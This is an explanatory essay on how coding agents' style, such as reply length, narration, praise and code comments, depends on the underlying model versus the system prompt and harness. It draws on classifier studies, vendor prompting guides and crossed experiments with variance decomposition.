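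Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same requests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 replies from each model and used 10,000 of them to train a classifier, a program that predicts which model wrote a reply. On the remaining replies, it picked the right model 97.1% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

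A second classifier was 96.3% accurate at identifying which of four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) wrote a reply. Its accuracy was still about 90% or more on replies to requests from other collections, including real users' conversations, so the patterns weren't limited to one set of requests.

To find out what gave the models away, the researchers removed or disguised parts of the replies and trained new classifiers on the results.

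| What the classifier received | Five chat models | Four small models |
|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Replies written under a 100-word limit | not tested | 93.0% |
| Replies written in plain text | not tested | 91.4% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Formatting marks only, with the words masked | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| Paraphrases by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% |
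| Chinese translations | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% | 57.5% |

The test with the 100-word limit is the closest to an instruction to be brief in a coding agent's system prompt. The small models followed the limit, but the classifier could still identify them. A prompt can apparently make several models equally brief without making them sound alike.

Word choice accounts for much of the remaining difference between models. GPT-4o favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". The first token of a reply was enough to identify the model with about 50% accuracy. Phrase bans like those in Mistral's and OpenCode's prompts target the opening of a reply.

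Sun and colleagues conclude from the paraphrases and translations that meaning distinguishes the models more than exact wording does. But a paraphrase usually also keeps the original's approximate length, layout and order of points, and the classifier could have used any of these. The summaries removed more of these cues, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 58.1%. That is still well above chance, so the models do seem to differ in what they include, though probably by less than the paraphrase result suggests.

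High accuracy can also come from many small differences. Suppose two models differ in how often they write "overall", and the gap is 0.6 times the normal variation between replies. A classifier using only that word would be right 62% of the time. With 25 unrelated differences of the same size, the combined gap is 0.6 × √25 = 3, and accuracy rises to 93%:

accuracy = Φ(gap / 2), so Φ(0.3) = 0.62 and Φ(1.5) = 0.93

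Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. A user might not notice any of the 25 differences. A developer therefore can't tell from the 97.1% how much longer or more flattering one model's replies will be.

### Similar training data, similar style

The same researchers ran two small training experiments that help explain where these habits come from. They fine-tuned the pre-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT-generated conversations. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%.

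They also did the reverse, fine-tuning one pre-trained model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on replies from Llama and, separately, on replies from Gemma. A classifier could tell the two fine-tuned models apart 98.9% of the time, although they had started with identical weights. In these experiments, the examples used in post-training affected style far more than the pre-trained model did. This fits OpenAI's account of how mentions of goblins could pass from one model to the next through reused outputs.

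Models from one family are harder to distinguish. Accuracy in telling apart four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, was 59.8%, compared with 25% by chance. A developer who moves to a smaller model from the same maker will probably see less change in style than one who changes makers, but some change is still likely.

These were all 2024 models answering general chat requests, not working as coding agents. Their particular phrases are probably out of date.

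### The same programming tasks for ten models

*Token Signatures of Code* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for code. The researchers used one harness, an open-source agent called AIDE, and changed only the model inside it. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each wrote 1,000 Python programs for each of 22 machine-learning competitions. The researchers then repeated the whole run, for a total of 440,000 programs. They used only AIDE's first step, in which the model drafts a solution from scratch, so no model was building on its own earlier code.

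They counted how often each program used each of the 500 most common words in the code. Then they trained a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about those counts, to tell two sets of programs apart. The tree was nearly always right when the sets came from different models. It did no better than chance when both sets came from the same model, which rules out ordinary variation between runs as the cause of the first result.

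Sometimes a single small habit was enough to tell the models apart. The Python option `exist_ok`, which prevents an error when a program creates a directory that already exists, appeared in 21,922 of GPT-5.2's 22,000 programs and only 20 of GPT-4o's. GPT-5.2 almost always made sure its output directory existed, a step GPT-4o almost always left out. Few people would call this a difference in personality, though it could matter if the directory is missing.

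Models from the same family wrote more similar comments than models from different families. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, for instance, were harder to tell apart by their comments than by their code. Randomness settings made little difference. Raising Claude Sonnet 4.5's temperature from 0.3 to 1 makes its word choices more varied, but the programs it wrote at the two settings were still hard to tell apart, with accuracy below 65%.

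### Why less printing did not turn Claude into o3

The clearest difference between programs written by OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was how often they used `print`, which makes a Python program display text while it runs. Claude used it 22 times per program on average. A program with fewer than ten uses was more likely to be o3's. Wang and colleagues measured what the programs display, not Claude's messages to the user, so their description of Claude as the more verbose model may not apply to those messages.

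They then added an instruction to Claude's prompt to keep output minimal and avoid "verbose prints, debug messages, chatty logs". Claude printed much less, and `print` was no longer the main difference from o3, but the tree still distinguished the two models almost perfectly.

To see how widely the remaining differences were spread across words, the researchers removed the most informative word, retrained the tree, and repeated this until no words were left. Their robustness score adds up how far the accuracy was from 50% at each step. If they removed all 500 words, the average accuracy across the steps is 0.5 plus the score divided by 500. For Claude with the new instruction against o3, that is 0.5 + 174.3/500 = 0.85.

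| Programs compared | Robustness | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's two runs with the original prompt | 1.0 | 50% |
| Claude with and without the new instruction | 106.3 | 71% |
| Claude with the new instruction and o3 | 174.3 | 85% |

By this measure, Claude with the new instruction was still closer to Claude without it than to o3. The other differences from o3 had probably been there all along. A decision tree splits on the most useful feature first, and `print` had separated the programs so well that the tree hardly needed any others. Once both models printed little, the tree had to use their other habits. The instruction gave Claude no reason to change habits such as how it names variables or handles files. To imitate o3 more fully, a developer would need to identify such habits and write instructions for each.

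The score of 174.3 measures the difference between Claude and o3 that remained after the instruction. To find out whether the instruction brought Claude closer to o3, we'd need to compare that score with the one for Claude's original programs.

The instruction also changed more than the number of `print` statements, since Claude's old and new programs could be told apart even without that word. Wang and colleagues think it altered subtler coding behaviours. A simpler explanation for part of the difference may be that their main method also counts words inside printed messages, so deleting a line that displays "Loading data" removes "Loading" and "data" as well. Their other counting method ignores print statements and would be a good way to check this.

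The counts weren't adjusted for program length either, and a longer program tends to contain more of every word. Some of the differences between models may therefore just be differences in length.

### Anthropic's descriptions of its models

Neither study measured narration, final messages or praise in a coding agent. The main evidence on these is what developers write about their own models. This evidence is weaker because developers mostly publish no measurements and usually compare a new model only with one of their earlier models.

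The table combines statements from Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5*, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* and guidance on the other models. A dash means only that the table has no statement on that point.

| Model | Reply length | Narration | Tone and formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | More concise than earlier models | May skip summaries | Factual reports, less "self-celebratory" |
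| Opus 4.7 | More verbose than its predecessor | – | – |
| Opus 4.8 | Varies with the complexity of the task | Regular updates | Direct, with "minimal validation-forward phrasing" and few emojis |
| Sonnet 5 | Varies with the complexity of the task | Regular updates | – |
| Opus 5 | Longer than earlier Opus models | Frequent, often with longer messages | Often mentions corrections to its earlier statements |
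| Fable 5.1 | – | Fewer updates than Fable 5 | Fewer stock phrases, less bold text, sometimes denser prose |

Model output has not become steadily shorter or longer with each release. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 came out within a few weeks of each other, but one produces more narration than its predecessor and the other produces less.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes its latest models in general as less verbose, in the same words Anthropic earlier used for Sonnet 4.5 alone. It then lists Opus 5 as an exception and says that Fable 5.1 has "the opposite tendency" to Opus 5 during agentic work. The general description therefore isn't much use for predicting a particular model's style.

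Only the entry for Opus 4.8 is about how the model responds to the user's contributions. "Validation-forward phrasing" presumably covers both praise, such as "Great question", and agreement, such as "You're right". The "self-celebratory" reports that Sonnet 4.5 writes less often are about the agent's own work, so they aren't praise of the user. Anthropic's guide to Opus 5 doesn't cover praise, so it isn't safe to assume that Opus 5 is as restrained as Opus 4.8.

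Fable 5.1 can also seem silent for a reason outside the model. Anthropic says the model's short progress notes come back in a special part of the response, which is empty unless the developer changes a display setting. Two products could therefore use the same model and prompt while only one shows its users any updates.

Anthropic released a newer model, Fable 5.2, in November 2026. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that, according to the company, early testers found it communicates more clearly than previous Fable models. Clearer communication could mean shorter replies or longer ones that explain more.

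### OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6 models

OpenAI's models have also shifted between wordy and concise. The Cursor team found GPT-5 too wordy, but OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as more concise and direct by default, and warns that developers of conversational products may have to prompt it for warmth. For developers who want concise replies, OpenAI says low verbosity is often a better starting point than the default, medium. It reports that GPT-6 Astra again tends towards detailed, formatted responses.

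Even that description may be out of date. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives 17 November as the release date of GPT-6.2 Astra, whose default style could differ from that of the first GPT-6 Astra.

Readers can't use these descriptions to rank models from different companies. Suppose OpenAI's replies fall from 300 words to 220 with a new model, while Anthropic's rise from 150 to 180. OpenAI could truthfully call its model more concise, and Anthropic could call its replies longer, but OpenAI's replies would still be longer than Anthropic's.

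### Why lower effort may not shorten a reply

Anthropic says lowering Opus 5's effort setting can reduce the model's thinking "without reliably shortening the visible response". For shorter responses, it recommends asking for brevity in the prompt and, if the system prompt is long, repeating the request briefly near the end.

Anthropic's general description of the effort setting lists text among the things it affects, so the setting may shorten replies on most models, and Opus 5 may be unusual. Anthropic doesn't publish reply lengths at different effort levels, so the size of the effect is unknown for every model.

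Fable 5.1 narrates less during long tasks as effort goes up, so raising effort to get more thorough work may also leave users with less information about its progress.

Effort settings also make it harder to compare models fairly. Anthropic warns that the same effort level doesn't produce the same amount of thinking on every model. It estimates that Sonnet 5 at medium effort is about as capable as Sonnet 4.6 at high, and advises developers to match models by thinking length rather than setting name. Sonnet 5 also thinks by default, unlike Sonnet 4.6.

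It's safer to measure the length of a reply in words than in tokens, because Sonnet 5 splits text into tokens differently from Sonnet 4.6 and produces about 30% more of them for the same text. A reply that is 200 tokens long in Sonnet 4.6 would be about 260 in Sonnet 5 with the same wording.

### Prompt edits for new models

Because defaults change between models, an instruction that suits one model may not suit the next. Sonnet 4.5 tends to skip summaries, so Anthropic suggests adding a line that asks for "a quick summary of the work you've done" after a task with tool calls. For Opus 4.8, it suggests removing instructions that force a status message after every few tool calls, because the model already gives regular updates.

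Developers may need to add a limit on narration for Opus 5, but Anthropic tells them to look for such limits and delete them when using Fable 5.1. Its example is "hold all findings for the final response", a line written for earlier models that readily gave updates. Rules against bullet points and bold text restrained models that overused formatting, but on Fable 5.1 they can suppress structure that the content needs.

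These are interactions in the sense used in the first section. The same limit on narration might bring Opus 5 down to a comfortable number of updates but leave Fable 5.1 almost silent. Anthropic says the interaction exists, but it doesn't publish counts of updates with and without the limit on both models, so we can't tell how large it is.

In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026), Anthropic announced that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. It had found conflicting instructions in records of its own staff's sessions. A single request might contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The company says Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but had to think harder to do so.

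Anthropic moved some of the removed text elsewhere. Guidance on code review and verification went into separate files, called skills, that the agent loads when it needs them, and instructions for using tools went into the tool descriptions. Cutting 80% of the system prompt therefore doesn't mean the model receives 80% less instruction over a whole session.

The rules on comments show how the approach changed:

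| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | "Default to writing no comments" | Write code that "reads like the surrounding code" |
| Amount | "One short line max" for any comment | Match the existing density of comments |
| Result in a heavily commented file | Few comments | Many comments |
| Result in a sparsely commented file | Few comments | Few comments |

The last two rows show what should happen if the model follows the rules. In a file with 20 comment lines per 100 lines of code, the new rule calls for about 20 in the next 100, while the old one called for almost none. A new project has no surrounding code to match, so the model's default style probably has more influence there.

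Anthropic says older models needed the strict rule because many of their comments were wrong without it, even though the rule did not suit some very complex code. It now trusts newer models to use their own judgment. This supports the earlier suggestion that rules about comments partly corrected a model's habits. With the shorter prompt, the result also depends more on the model and the project.

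Anthropic reports "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations" after the cut. Those evaluations measure coding performance, and an agent could pass just as many tests while writing twice as many comments or much longer final messages. The evaluations may also miss some losses in quality. The word limits that Anthropic withdrew in April 2026 had passed its first tests too.

Anthropic doesn't say whether instructions about reply length or praise were among the cuts. If they were, longer replies after a switch from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 in Claude Code could have come from the new model's defaults, the loss of those instructions, or both.

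## How to measure the prompt's share and the model's share

Comparing finished products raises the same problem as a new release of Claude Code, because two products usually differ in both model and system prompt. Researchers have shown that coding agents have recognisable styles, but comparing products doesn't reveal where those styles come from.

### Recognising agents by their pull requests

Taher Ghaleb of Trent University published two studies in 2026 on whether a program can identify which coding agent wrote a pull request. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, with a title, a description and one or more commits, which are saved sets of edits, each with a short message. Both studies used the same 33,580 GitHub pull requests, written by Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code.

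*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, January 2026) described each pull request with 41 numbers, such as the average length of its commit messages, the number of bullet points in its description and the density of comments in its code. A classifier trained on these numbers to identify which of five agents wrote each pull request reached an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. But Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests and was the easiest to recognise, along with Copilot, at 0.99. Claude Code wrote only 458 and scored 0.67. The average is 0.89 if all five agents count equally.

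In August, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) added the text itself to the analysis. A language model converted each title, description and commit message into a list of numbers, and did the same for the added code. For the comparison below, Ghaleb used at most 2,500 pull requests per agent so that Codex wouldn't dominate the result.

| What the classifier received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Code changes | 0.589 |
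| Title and description | 0.825 |
| Title, description and commit messages | 0.890 |
| All of that text and the 41 numbers | 0.909 |
| All of that text, the 41 numbers and the code changes | 0.907 |

Adding the code to the text barely helped identify the agents. Ghaleb tried four ways of representing the code, and the best raised the score from 0.890 for text alone to 0.892.

This seems to conflict with *Token Signatures of Code*, where the words in a program were enough to tell models apart almost perfectly, but the models in that study wrote whole programs for the same competitions. A pull request usually changes an existing project, and following its conventions will hide some of the agent's own habits. Ghaleb's method also used only the first 4,000 characters of added code and averaged over them, which could make a small habit, such as GPT-5.2's use of `exist_ok`, hard to detect.

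Pull request descriptions also differ from the messages an agent writes to its user. A description has to explain a change to reviewers who didn't see the work being done, so an agent that writes long descriptions could still write short final messages.

### Automatic text that looks like style

Some agents add a line to their commit messages that names the product, such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude". Programmers call this a trailer. Its wording is fixed, so it isn't evidence of how the model writes, but it can distort measurements of style. The message "Fix date parsing" has one line. With a trailer it has several, so a program that measures detail by counting lines will rate it as more detailed.

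Ghaleb found that 55% of Copilot's commit messages and 84% of Devin's had more than one line. After he removed trailers and other text that identified the product, the figures fell to 2% and 28%. Claude Code's messages were longer even without this text, with a median of 231 characters, compared with 58 for the agent with the next-highest median.

The August study found that Codex's commit messages are short, with a median of only 35 characters, and that its titles and descriptions are short too. This contradicts the January study, which treated multi-line messages as a distinguishing feature of Codex and concluded that Codex writes unusually detailed ones. The mistake came from a score that measures how much a feature helps the classifier. A feature can help because an agent has very little of it, so the score has to be read together with whether the agent has more or less of the feature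 than other agents.

Trailers cause a further problem for Claude Code. Its pull requests were identified for the dataset by their trailer, so a classifier that reads the trailer is only recovering the label. In the full collection, Claude Code's F1 score was 0.72 with all the identifying text and 0.45 without it. For the five agents together, weighted by their number of pull requests, the score fell only from 0.973 to 0.947, so the other agents are recognisable mostly by features other than their trailers.

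### Why neither study can credit the model or the prompt

The dataset records which agent wrote each pull request, but Ghaleb's analysis has no information about the model or system prompt behind it. Copilot, for example, opened 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". This regularity suggests that its maker wrote the step into the harness or the prompt, but the model could also have learned it in training. To find out, someone would have to run a different model in Copilot's harness and see whether the commit still appeared.

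Ghaleb also trained the classifier on the earliest 70% of the pull requests and tested it on the latest 30%. The weighted score fell slightly, from 0.947 to 0.933. If a product's style persisted after its model changed, that would suggest the style came from the harness, but the test doesn't show when each product changed its model or prompt.

Studies of how agents work also have trouble separating the harness's effect from the model's. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) gives the example of a study that compared OpenHands running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with another agent, Prometheus, running DeepSeek-V3. Because the harness and the model both differed, any difference in behaviour could come from either.

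Comparing products can even lead to the wrong conclusion about which model is wordier. Suppose two models write final messages of these average lengths under two system prompts.

| | Prompt P | Prompt Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 120 words | 60 words |
| Model B | 200 words | 70 words |

One company sells model A with prompt P, and another sells model B with prompt Q. Their products write messages of 120 and 70 words, respectively. Model B writes more than model A under either prompt, so the second product's messages are shorter because of its prompt. Customers who compare the two products might wrongly conclude that model B is more concise.

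### Dividing the variation into shares

A crossed design avoids this error by filling in the whole table. Researchers run every model under every prompt, on the same tasks and with the same tools and settings, and repeat each combination several times. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, divide the results of such an experiment into four parts. They compare harnesses, but the same formula works for prompts:

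y = μ + α + β + γ + ε

Here y is the result of one run, such as the length of a final message, and μ is the average of all the runs. The model effect α is a model's average minus μ, and the prompt effect β is a prompt's average minus μ. The interaction γ is what remains of the average for a combination of model and prompt after subtracting μ, α and β. The error ε is a single run's result minus the average for its combination.

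In the example, μ is 112.5 words. Model A averages 90 words and model B averages 135, so their effects are −22.5 and +22.5. Prompt P averages 160 words and prompt Q averages 65, which gives effects of +47.5 and −47.5. From these effects alone, model A under prompt P should write

112.5 − 22.5 + 47.5 = 137.5 words

It actually writes 120, so the interaction for that combination is −17.5. The interaction is the same size in the other three combinations, and positive in two of them. By the definition in the first section, the interaction is 70 words, because prompt Q shortens model A's messages by 60 words and model B's by 130. The formula here divides those 70 words equally among the four combinations.

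To get shares, square each effect and divide by the total. Squaring prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling out.

| Source | Size of effect | Squared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 22.5 | 506.25 | 16.5% |
| Prompt | 47.5 | 2,256.25 | 73.5% |
| Interaction | 17.5 | 306.25 | 10.0% |

The example leaves out run-to-run variation. If individual messages typically differed by 40 words from the average for their combination of prompt and model, that would add 1,600 (40 squared) to the total variance. The prompt's share would then fall to 48%, even though its effect on length, measured in words, would be the same.

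If we replace prompt Q with one that closely resembles P, model A might write 110 words and model B 185. The models' averages then become 115 and 192.5, and the prompts' averages become 160 and 147.5. The squared effects are 1,501.6 for the model, 39.1 for the prompt and 1.6 for the interaction, so the model's share is 97%.

The prompt's share fell sharply because the two prompts now contain nearly equivalent instructions, not because either model changed. A share therefore applies only to the prompts and models in a particular experiment, and a figure such as "70% prompt" can't describe coding agents in general. A developer choosing between two prompts will learn more from the effects measured in words, which show how much longer or shorter her agent's messages will be.

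The shares also depend on how researchers measure length. Prompt Q cuts model A's messages by 50% and model B's by 65%, so its effects on the two models are more alike in percentages than in words. Using the logarithm of the word count turns equal percentage changes into equal differences. With this measure, the interaction's share falls from 10% to under 4%, and the prompt's share rises from 73.5% to 84%.

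### Why each combination needs several runs

An agent can give different results when it repeats the same task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, repeating each combination ten times on 500 programming tasks. The share of solved tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs with the same setup. A temperature of 0, which in theory makes a model choose the most probable token every time, didn't remove the variation. At that setting, Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks in one harness.

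Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these early differences led to different solutions. Narration and final messages probably vary for the same reason, since an agent that approaches the task differently has different things to report. But the study measured only success, so it doesn't show how much message length varies.

With a single run per combination, researchers can't tell this variation apart from the effects they want to measure. Suppose the length of a message has a standard deviation of 40 words between runs. In the two-by-two example, chance would then add an average of

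40² / 4 = 400

to each of the three squared effects. The real interaction contributes only 306, so it would be lost in the noise. With ten runs per combination, chance would add 40, and the interaction would be much easier to see.

*Brittlebench* (2026) measures how changes to a prompt affect models' answers to test questions, with only one run for each version of each question. Run-to-run variation is therefore counted in the prompt's share, so the paper presents that share as an upper limit.

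Running more trials can't make up for testing too few models. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), researchers can reduce some of their uncertainty by averaging over more test items, repetitions and prompt wordings that ask for the same thing. To account for the effects of the model, temperature or scoring method, they have to try several options and report how the result changes. Averaging over Codex's friendly and pragmatic personalities would hide the effect that a study of style is trying to measure, because those prompts ask for different things.

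### How much the harness changes success

Several teams have run crossed experiments on harnesses. In coding, changing the harness usually had a small effect on how many tasks an agent solved. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. The agents solved between 38% and 50% of the tasks. Changing the harness never moved a model's score by more than 8 percentage points, and most of the differences could have been due to chance.

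*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks, enough to detect smaller effects, with one run per combination. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, which went from 84.1% of tasks in Pi to 91.6% in OpenCode. The choice of harness mattered much more for Inkling than for the other two models, which is an interaction between model and harness.

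The effect was larger in a small experiment on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in the benchmark's four built-in harnesses. Switching harnesses changed a model's average score by up to 0.267, or four of the 15 tasks. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and came last in another. But each model attempted each task only once per harness, and the researchers say noise could be about as large as the differences.

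Wang and colleagues ran the largest design, with five models, five harnesses and three repetitions on 107 medical tasks. The harnesses included Claude Code and Codex, running open models such as Gemma and GPT-OSS. These are the shares from the three studies that calculated them:

| Study | Model | Harness | Interaction | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
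| Dan and colleagues | 2.65% | 0.29% | 0.36% | 96.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.8% | 2.9% | not given | not given |

The harness seems about 40 times as important in the first row as in the second, but the two studies divided different totals. Dan and colleagues analysed whether each attempt succeeded, so their total includes the differences between easy and hard tasks (31.7%) and the remaining variation within tasks (65.0%). Wang and colleagues first averaged the scores over all tasks of the same kind, which removed the differences between those tasks and much of the noise.

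The two results look much more alike if we compare only the model, the harness and their interaction. The shares are then roughly 71%, 15% and 15% in the medical study and 80%, 9% and 11% in the programming study. In both, the choice of model mattered most for success. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite order, but they draw no conclusion from the exact sizes because their sample was so small.

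Wang and colleagues add the interaction to the harness's share and say that together they account for about a quarter of the variation. This is correct, but adding the interaction to the model's share would be equally valid and would give 70%. The interaction depends on both the harness and the model, so reporting it separately is clearer.

Their study also contains a real example of the problem with prompts P and Q. On tasks that required finding facts in long patient histories, changing the harness produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model. When they kept the same harnesses and tasks but only three of the five models, the figure rose to 1.45, so the harness appeared to matter more than the model.

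### What these studies can say about system prompts

Most of these experiments changed the system prompt together with the rest of the harness. Wang and colleagues ran each harness nearly as released, so the prompt, the way the harness handled a long history, and its check that the agent had submitted an answer may all have contributed to the 12%. The prompt's effect could even be larger than the harness's total effect if another part of the harness worked in the opposite direction.

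Vats and Golev, by contrast, used almost the same system prompt in all three harnesses. Only the vocabulary for turns and a short paragraph about each harness's tools differed. Their results mostly concern the rest of the harness.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues built a simple harness and turned off one of three features at a time. Without the planning feature, which included a tool, related instructions and a plan displayed on every turn, GPT-OSS-120B stopped much earlier on browser tasks, and its median number of turns fell from 176.5 to 63. Qwen3.6 showed no clear change in its success on the same tasks. This experiment is closer to what a study of prompts would need, because researchers could use such a harness to remove a line about brevity or praise. However, none of the three features was an instruction about style.

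### Why total tokens are a poor measure of visible text

The harness had a much larger effect on token use than on success. In Vats and Golev's experiment, Qwen 3.6 Plus used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode, roughly 40 times as many. The system prompts were nearly identical, so their wording can't explain most of this gap. The number of turns was also similar, at 18 and 22 per task.

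Vats and Golev suggest that the harnesses sent different amounts of context on each turn and may also have counted tokens differently. Goose's figure works out to only about 750 tokens per turn, including all input, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. A harness that sends its system prompt and the conversation history on every turn would normally need far more than 750, so part of the gap may come from how the tokens were counted.

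Other studies found smaller but still substantial effects. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every harness. In the medical study, one Gemma model used 4 million tokens per browser task in Hermes and 20 million in Codex.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the agents with high totals were more talkative. Suppose an agent works for 20 turns. Its first request contains 10,000 tokens, and every turn adds 1,000 tokens of tool results and other text, which the harness sends again on each later turn. The model reads a total of

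20 × 10,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 19) = 390,000 tokens

If the agent writes 40 tokens of narration per turn, its user sees 800 tokens of it, or 0.2% of that total. Doubling the narration would raise the total by only about 2%, even counting the extra text the harness resends to the model on later turns. If longer tool results made every turn add 3,000 tokens instead of 1,000, the total would nearly double, but the user would see no more text.

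Counting only the tokens that the model writes would be better, but these include code, tool calls and often thinking, and their number depends heavily on whether the task is going well. Dan and colleagues found that a typical failed run contained 1.6 to 2.0 times as many written tokens as a typical successful one with the same model and harness. A model that fails more often could therefore look wordier just because it gets stuck more often.

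Vats and Golev also counted turns in which the agent neither changed a file nor issued a new command. With both models, OpenCode had about two such turns per task and Goose had 0.2 to 0.3. A user has to wait through these turns, but the count doesn't show whether the agent wrote to the user during them.

### Experiments that score the text itself

The closest crossed study of text covers creative writing tasks, not coding. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) measures the quantity and originality of output and divides the variation in each score by source.

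| | Model | Prompt | Repeated runs of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 51.3% | 4.2% | 33.7% |
| Originality | 40.9% | 36.4% | 10.6% |

The same prompts had almost no influence on one feature of the text and a large influence on another, so developers can't rely on a prompt's effect on length to predict its effect on tone. Prompts that set different word limits would probably have had a much larger share than 4.2%, so that figure doesn't show that prompts are bad at controlling quantity in general.

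Nobody seems to have published a crossed experiment that scores a coding agent's tone, praise or message length. Sun and colleagues compared models on the same requests, and Breunig and nilenso gave one model two vendors' prompts, but neither study tested every combination of model and prompt for a coding agent.

Such an experiment wouldn't need many combinations. Researchers could put three models in one harness and run each with no system prompt, with the text of Codex's friendly personality, and with that text without the instruction to point out people's strengths. Comparing the last two conditions would show what that instruction adds in each model. Some of the tasks should include a user who corrects the agent, as in a test of the phrase "You're absolutely right". The prompts also mustn't mention tools that the harness lacks.

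OpenCode's prompts vary with the model, so researchers would need to replace them to keep the comparison fair. Barbaste and colleagues found that its prompts for Claude, Codex and Meta models describe the model as "the best coding agent on the planet", while its default prompt uses "an interactive CLI tool". Researchers should check the full request that reaches each model and publish it. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) includes the exact text of its prompts because the wording, order, length and position of an instruction may each affect what a model does.

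*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research on models' stock phrases, recommends that human raters score replies without knowing which model wrote them, and that they record praise, politeness and empathy separately. It also recommends reporting length, because a longer reply has more room for any phrase to appear. Suppose one agent praises its user once in every five messages of 100 words, and another once in every three messages of 300 words. The second agent gives more praise per message but less per word. A user who reads every message would notice the difference per message, but the difference per word is more useful for finding out whether an agent praises more readily or just writes more.

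## How far style can be predicted in a new deployment

Suppose a developer likes how Claude Opus 5 reports its work in Claude Code and wants the same style in her own tool. She could run the model in Anthropic's agent kit, in another company's harness, or directly through the API with no harness. The weights are the same in each case, but the instructions differ.

### One model in five deployments

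| Deployment | System prompt | Project instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic's | Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md |
| Agent kit with the preset | Anthropic's, plus any text the developer appends | Depends on her settings |
| Agent kit with a custom prompt | The developer's | Depends on her settings |
| Another company's harness | Usually that company's | Only if the harness reads that file |
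| Bare API | The developer's, or none | None, unless she adds the text herself |

The kit is called the Claude Agent SDK. Anthropic's *Modifying system prompts* recommends the preset, `claude_code`, for coding tools where a person watches and steers the work, and a custom prompt for agents with a different identity or different permissions. The preset includes Claude Code's instructions on tone and verbosity, so it should come closest to the style she liked. The style may still differ if she had chosen an output style in Claude Code (a saved configuration such as "Explanatory"), because Anthropic says the kit loads output styles only when the developer configures it to read the user's or the project's settings.

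The kit's default has also changed. In November 2025, Anthropic described it as an empty system prompt. By April 2026, Anthropic's Japanese edition, *システムプロンプトの変更*, described it as a minimal prompt with essential tool instructions and none of Claude Code's guidance on response style. Developers who rely on the default should check what it contains in their version.

A developer who writes a custom prompt loses instructions she may not have known about, such as Claude Code's guidance on delegation. Anthropic says Opus 5 hands work to subagents more readily than earlier models, so her agent might start more subagents than Claude Code does with the same model. Claude Code can also change in ways her agent does not, as it did with the word limits of April 2026, which did not affect the API.

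Even a developer's own project file may have less influence in another company's harness. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code introduces CLAUDE.md with a statement that its contents "OVERRIDE any default behavior". Codex puts AGENTS.md under a plain heading and inside a tag marked as instructions. The agent may also not read the file at all. McMillan's *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested a version of Claude Code that read AGENTS.md only if CLAUDE.md imported it, so a team that moved from Codex with only an AGENTS.md would have lost its style rules.

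Habits learned in training should persist through all these moves, as GPT-5.5's references to goblins did when it ran in OpenClaw. A developer can use the bare API to check reply length and praise, but not whether the model narrates its tool calls, because it has no tools to call there.

### One prompt through a model upgrade

Suppose a developer keeps her prompt but changes the model. Anthropic says Opus 5 works well with prompts written for Opus 4.8, but tells developers to delete instructions such as "include a final verification step". Opus 5 already checks its work, so these instructions make it check too much. Anthropic says deleting them saves tokens with no loss in quality.

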